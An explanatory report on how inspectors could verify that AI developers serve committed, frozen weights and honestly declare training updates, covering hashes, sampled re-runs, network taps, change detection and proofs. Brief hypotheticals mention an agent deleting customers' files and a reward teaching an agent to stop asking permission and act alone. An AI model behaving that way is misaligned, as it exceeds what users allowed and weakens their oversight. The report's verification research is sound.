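### Committing to a frozen model

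A developer can declare its weights without revealing them. It runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters (a hash), and gives the hash to the inspector. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash is therefore a cryptographic commitment. If the developer later swaps the file, the new file's hash won't match the one the inspector holds. A Merkle tree, which hashes a file in pieces and then hashes those hashes, lets the developer prove what one layer of the model contains while keeping the rest secret.

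A commitment covers a file in storage, but the servers could load a different one. To check for this, the inspector re-runs a sample of customers' requests. Suppose a developer commits to a coding agent's checkpoint on 1 March, and the inspector later draws the retry-loop request at random. The inspector's machine confirms that the weights match the commitment, then reads the request and the recorded answer. The original server chose each token by scoring the candidates, adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total. If the developer recorded the seed (the starting value of the random-number generator), the inspector can add the same random numbers. At one point the committed weights give a total of 5.4 for opening the build tool's folder and 4.6 for opening the retry code. The recorded answer opens the retry code even though its total is 0.8 lower, which is evidence that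 the server used other weights.

A single gap proves little, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) averages the gaps over many tokens. The paper tests three open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Over 98% of tokens matched when the server followed its declared settings. The method detected a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, the compression of stored context to 8 bits.

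These tests covered compression, seeds and sampling settings. A five-hour update changes the weights slightly, so it may be harder to detect. The hardest model to test was a mixture of experts, as Composer 2 is. When the honest comparison runs came from different types of chip, the standard score could not detect a small change in how randomly that model chose its tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed copies of the model's internal activations, and this detected 4-bit compression within two tokens. Comparing activations should work better for small updates, because activations can differ even when the chosen tokens are the same.

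The number of requests to re-run doesn't depend on how many requests the product serves. If the developer serves undeclared weights for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the earlier formula for at least one success in repeated attempts. Re-running a request is also faster than serving it, because the model can process the finished answer all at once. For sessions of 100,000 tokens on a model the size of Composer 2, 300 re-runs would take about 1.3 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, compared with 889 chip-hours to serve one five-hour cycle in the earlier example.

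### Why an honest server can fail

Chips round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 0.4. If the chip adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, the total rounds to 1,001. A server's order of additions can change with the number of requests it processes together, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always picked its highest-scoring token.

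One remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own. Cankaya instead proposes leaving the server unchanged and recording the conditions of each run. In tests on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit whenever the chip type, software, number format, division of the model between chips and batch size were the same, except with certain routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Only the batch size normally changes between requests, so the developer has to log one extra whole number for each forward pass.

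If the inspector can re-run the computation exactly, they don't have to allow for noise that arises without any change to the model, so small updates should be much easier to detect. The inspector may not need the same chips to do this. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors, and it predicted the exact results of several types of Nvidia chip. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, and the emulator is still an unoptimised proof of concept.

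### Cankaya's system for securing the log

Re-runs can miss a change in the model if the developer controls the log, because the developer could show the inspector only the requests that went to servers with the old weights. Cankaya's draft verification system addresses this by recording all traffic to and from the AI servers.

1. A network tap copies the data passing into and out of a group of servers. It sends out only hashes of that data.
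2. The developer keeps the original data, with a manifest of which hashes belong to which request, answer or file.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the developer has to supply the matching data to an audit room inside its own data centre.
4. Separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and look for forbidden uses.
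5. The room releases a result only if the computers agree. By default the result identifies the hashes checked and reveals nothing about the customer.

In this design, each side relies on its own small, simple computer, so there is no need for a chip that both sides trust, which Cankaya considers close to impossible to make. The small computer can hand the heavy calculations to ordinary AI chips, but it never gives those chips the developer's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't simply return that answer.

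Missing data counts as a failed check. This rule conflicts with promises developers make to customers, because zero-retention agreements require a provider to discard the prompt and users can delete their conversations. The inspector would have to re-run such requests before the data is deleted or accept that some can't be checked, and a developer could serve different weights for those requests.

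Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but parts of the system don't exist yet, such as a device that uses only fixed circuits to strip hidden signals from traffic. Training would also be harder to monitor than customer use. A tap around a few hundred chips can record customers' requests and the model's answers, but monitoring a large training run may require a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its much faster internal links.

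### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can look for changes without the developer's help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that a service reports for the first token of its answers at different times. This method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of other methods. A test on hundreds of public services also found dozens of unexplained shifts. The method works only if the service reports probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one that needs only the answers.

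Such a test could show that a supposedly frozen agent had changed, but not why. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a test designed to detect any of several changes, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, compression and a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A positive result would give the inspector a good reason to ask for the weights and check whether they match the frozen checkpoint's commitment.

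### When the model may change

If the rule permits some updates, a new set of weights is no longer a breach in itself. The inspector has to find out how the developer produced it. Baker and colleagues list a declared training history among the conditions an inspector could impose on any model in large-scale use. Under one of Cankaya's example rules, developers would commit every checkpoint and its training data to an independent body. For a live loop, each entry in the history could take this form:

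entry = hash(old checkpoint, training data, rewards, code and settings, new checkpoint)

The old checkpoint in each entry has to be the new checkpoint from the previous entry. If the inspector records when each hash arrives, the developer can't invent the history afterwards.

An update every five hours adds 1,752 entries a year. The hashes take up almost no space, but re-running an update requires the weights and running averages from just before it. For Composer 2, those take up about 14.6 terabytes per update (14 bytes per parameter, excluding gradients), or about 25 petabytes a year. A developer could keep every tenth state and recalculate the others when asked, but each check would then take more compute.

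### Re-running part of an update

An inspector can check an update by repeating the training from the old checkpoint on the declared data and comparing the result with the new checkpoint. Repeating all of the training would double the compute used for the update, so Baker and colleagues suggest repeating only the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that divides the work more finely. During fine-tuning, it splits the model into blocks of layers, records the numbers that pass between blocks and commits to their hashes. The customer who ordered the fine-tuning can then choose a range of layers and steps to check. The check runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can prove which program it ran. It first confirms that the records match their hashes, which shows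 that nobody altered them, and then repeats the calculation to show that it was correct.

The earlier example update trained on 1% of a 5-billion-token cycle, in 25 steps of 2 million tokens. Re-running one step would take about 16 chip-minutes at 40% utilisation. If the developer faked one step in every update, checking one random step each time would have a 4% chance of catching a fake in any given cycle, and a 95% chance of catching at least one within 75 cycles (about 16 days). A developer who faked only one step in total would probably escape detection. Baker and colleagues therefore also want quick tests on every part of the record, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights where a developer might have joined two unrelated training runs.

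Training software also has to add numbers in a repeatable order if the inspector wants an exact match. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that this added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. An approximate match avoids the extra time but leaves the developer some room to hide changes.

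Even an exact match doesn't show where the data came from. The training program receives tokens and rewards, and it computes the same new weights whether a customer or a simulated user wrote the messages. If the developer relabels 10,000 customer sessions as simulated tasks, the inspector can reproduce the update exactly and still be wrong about the source of the data.

### Why a random order works poorly for live data

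A developer might also search for innocent data that would turn the old weights into the new ones, and declare that instead of the data it used. Baker and colleagues therefore want a declaration to be unique, meaning that a developer couldn't produce one that passes the checks without doing the declared work. Because the developer commits to its data before the order is set, the random data order mentioned earlier defeats any forgery that relies on a carefully arranged sequence.

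The defence assumes that all the data exist before training starts. In a live loop, Monday's sessions train the checkpoint that serves Tuesday's customers. An inspector can't shuffle the two days' sessions together, because Tuesday's would have gone differently without Monday's update.

Within a single cycle, the developer has the whole batch before it starts the update, so it could shuffle the sessions, but the gain would be small. If the developer makes one update from the batch, it adds up the gradients of all the sessions, and their order affects the sum only through rounding. The developer also still chooses which sessions to keep and how to score them.

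Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the new data don't come from a process that would help a forger. For a live loop, the inspector could re-run the old checkpoint on some sessions to confirm that it produced the agent's side. The customer's side can't be re-run, so the inspector needs other records to show that a customer wrote it.

### Records that could establish origin

Six kinds of record could connect an update to particular sessions.

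| Record | What it proves | Privacy protection | What staff could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session logs | That a training episode matches a real session | Logs stay on site, and the inspector learns only whether they match | Whether the company keeps other logs |
| Reward definitions | How the developer scored a session, if the inspector can recalculate the score | The inspector runs the scoring code but can't copy it | Why the company chose each reward |
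| Data permissions | Whether the customer allowed training at the time | Codes replace customers' names | Whether anyone bypassed the permission filter |
| Training manifests | Which episodes, code and checkpoint the developer declared for an update | The manifest lists hashes instead of contents | Whether a batch had a false label |
| Evaluation results | How the agent's measured abilities changed | The weights stay on site, and the developer doesn't see the inspector's test tasks | Which results the company left out |
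| Release times | Whether the checkpoint went into service after the sessions and tests | Little, unless the times reveal business plans | Why the company released or withdrew a checkpoint |

Suppose the retry-loop session ends at 9:10 and the inspector receives its hash a minute later. The customer has allowed training. The same hash appears in the manifest for an update at 13:00, and the scoring code gives the declared reward. The new checkpoint goes into service at 14:00 after testing. If the inspector can also reproduce the update, the records together are strong evidence that this session helped train that checkpoint.

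Showing that no customer's session went into an update is harder. The developer would have to show that every item in the training data, or at least in a large random sample of it, came from another source. According to Baker and colleagues, the developer could point to the item's place in a public dataset, name the company that supplied it or produce the program that generated it. If the item was a simulated session, the inspector could re-run both the agent and the simulated user.

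Each of these origins could conceal customers' data. A supplier might be reselling sessions it got from the developer, or a model might have rewritten real sessions as practice tasks. In the second case, the inspector would find a genuine program that generated the tasks, and would need to check what data the developer gave it. Searching the serving logs for exact copies wouldn't reveal rewritten sessions.

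The new weights may also contain evidence of training on customer sessions. Baker and colleagues list a test based on models' tendency to memorise their most recent training data. An inspector could compare how well the old and new checkpoints predict certain customers' sessions, using other sessions as a control. A reinforcement-learning update that uses each session once would probably leave a weaker trace than ordinary training, and it would make the actions in badly scored sessions less likely.

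Staff testimony is most useful for establishing where training data came from, which re-running can't show, because the people who built the data pipeline know what goes into it. An inspector could separately ask the engineers who store the logs and those who start the training where a batch came from, and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Running an automated loop may require only a few people to know about it.

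### A style update trained on agent sessions

Suppose a developer is allowed to update its agent for safety and style, and does so by training on long agent sessions. It rewards clear, polite messages and ignores whether the agent finished the task. A rule against training on agent sessions would forbid this regardless of the result, while a rule against increasing agentic capability would forbid it only if the agent could do more afterwards.

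The declared purpose doesn't answer the second question. For example, a reward for short messages might teach an agent to stop asking for permission and so work alone for longer. The inspector would have to check the reward definition and then test the agent on long tasks before and after the update.

The inspector should compare each checkpoint with the version first approved, as well as with the one before it, because small gains accumulate. If the agent completes about half of 1,000 test tasks, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A gain of 0.1 points would be undetectable, but 144 such gains in a month would add up to about 14 points.

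A safety update can make an agent act less independently. For example, if customers complain that an agent deleted their files, the developer might use those sessions to teach it to ask first. A ban on training with agent sessions would block that improvement. A rule could instead allow such updates after approval, but this would slow the five-hour cycle if approval took days.

### Notes and skills with fixed weights

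An agent can also improve while its weights stay the same. Suppose it writes itself a note after the retry-loop session that this build tool can make an old error reappear. The next time a customer reports a similar fault, the software adds the note to the request and the agent finds the cause sooner. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* describes a framework in which agents write small programs as they work and keep them for later use. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, saved memories worked about as quickly as updates to a separate model for each user.

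This isn't deployment learning as defined here, and a rule that defined training as a change to the weights wouldn't cover it. The hash of the weights would still match, and no backward pass would appear in the compute account or the power record. A rule about agentic capability would cover it if the rule applied to the whole system, including the notes, instructions and tools.

Re-running requests could help enforce such a rule. The notes are part of what the model reads, so the inspector can't reproduce an answer unless the developer supplies them. The inspector could then run a set of tasks with and without the notes. If the agent completed 40% of them without the notes and 60% with them, the notes would account for the 20-percentage-point difference.

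Commitments can also cover the saved material, and Cankaya's example rule includes the software around a model (its scaffold) as well as its checkpoints. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A developer could add a shared library of skills to such a list and seek approval for each new version.

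Private notes are harder to approve in advance, because every customer has different ones and they can change after each session. A rule that counted every saved note as training would also cover an agent that remembers how a customer likes dates written. A more practical rule might exempt notes about one customer's project and require approval for skills that the developer shares with all customers. Under that rule, an agent could still become much more capable for a single customer as it builds up years of notes.

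Some systems combine the two kinds of learning. The same survey describes reinforcement learning that teaches agents to manage their own memory. A developer could do that training before release and then freeze the weights. A rule about agentic training would cover the reinforcement learning, but only a capability rule would cover what the agent later learned from its notes.

### Trust and readiness

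Several proposals replace re-runs with proofs or certificates, and they differ in what the inspector must trust. A chip could sign a certificate for each answer, confirming which input and weights produced it, but the inspector would then have to trust the chip's maker. *Beyond Training* (2026) found academic designs for such certificates but no company that sells them.

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, so the inspector could rely on mathematics instead of a chip maker. Speed has been the main obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, based on 803 seconds per token. But Cankaya says that time covered 2,048 tokens in a single pass. If so, proving a finished answer of that length would take about 13 minutes,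 which may be fast enough to check a random sample of answers.

Proofs of this kind also need their own, slower commitment to the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that a developer can make this commitment once and reuse it while the weights stay fixed. A live loop would need a new one for every checkpoint. Karvonen and colleagues report a time of 986 seconds to make the commitment for the 13-billion-parameter model. At the same rate, one chip would need about 22 hours for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, so the developer would have to split the work across several chips to finish within a five-hour cycle.

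The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it assumes that the developer trained the model correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proofs for the training itself, which they estimate would add about 2% to 10% overhead and take 36 months to reach a working demonstration. The developer would commit to the data, starting weights and model design in advance, then to intermediate results as training proceeds. Network taps would provide an independent record. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning after pretraining, so it couldn't verify updates to Composer 2.

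| Check | What the inspector has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) | That the tested service is the one customers use | Already run on hundreds of services |
| Statistical re-runs (Karvonen and colleagues) | Its own copy of the model and software, and a complete log | Usable now with open models |
| Exact re-runs (Cankaya) | A complete log, since a re-run can expose false batch sizes | Works in tests, but the emulator needs to be faster |
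| Taps and an audit room (Cankaya) | Physical security and its own simple computers | A working draft with some parts unbuilt |
| Certificates for each answer (*Beyond Training*) | The chip's maker | Academic designs only |
| Re-runs of fine-tuning (*Trusting What You Cannot See*) | The trusted execution environment | A research system |
| Proofs of training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | The proof software and the network taps | About three years from a demonstration, without reinforcement learning |
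| Staff reports (Baker and colleagues) | That someone who knows will speak | Could start soon |

How much can be taken on trust depends on who is inspecting. A national regulator with the power to enter a data centre and question staff could already ask a domestic company for hashes of its checkpoints, logs and manifests, and re-run samples on the company's own hardware under supervision. Rival governments would have to assume that the developer, its government and its chip suppliers might be working together, which is why Cankaya's system needs so much extra equipment.
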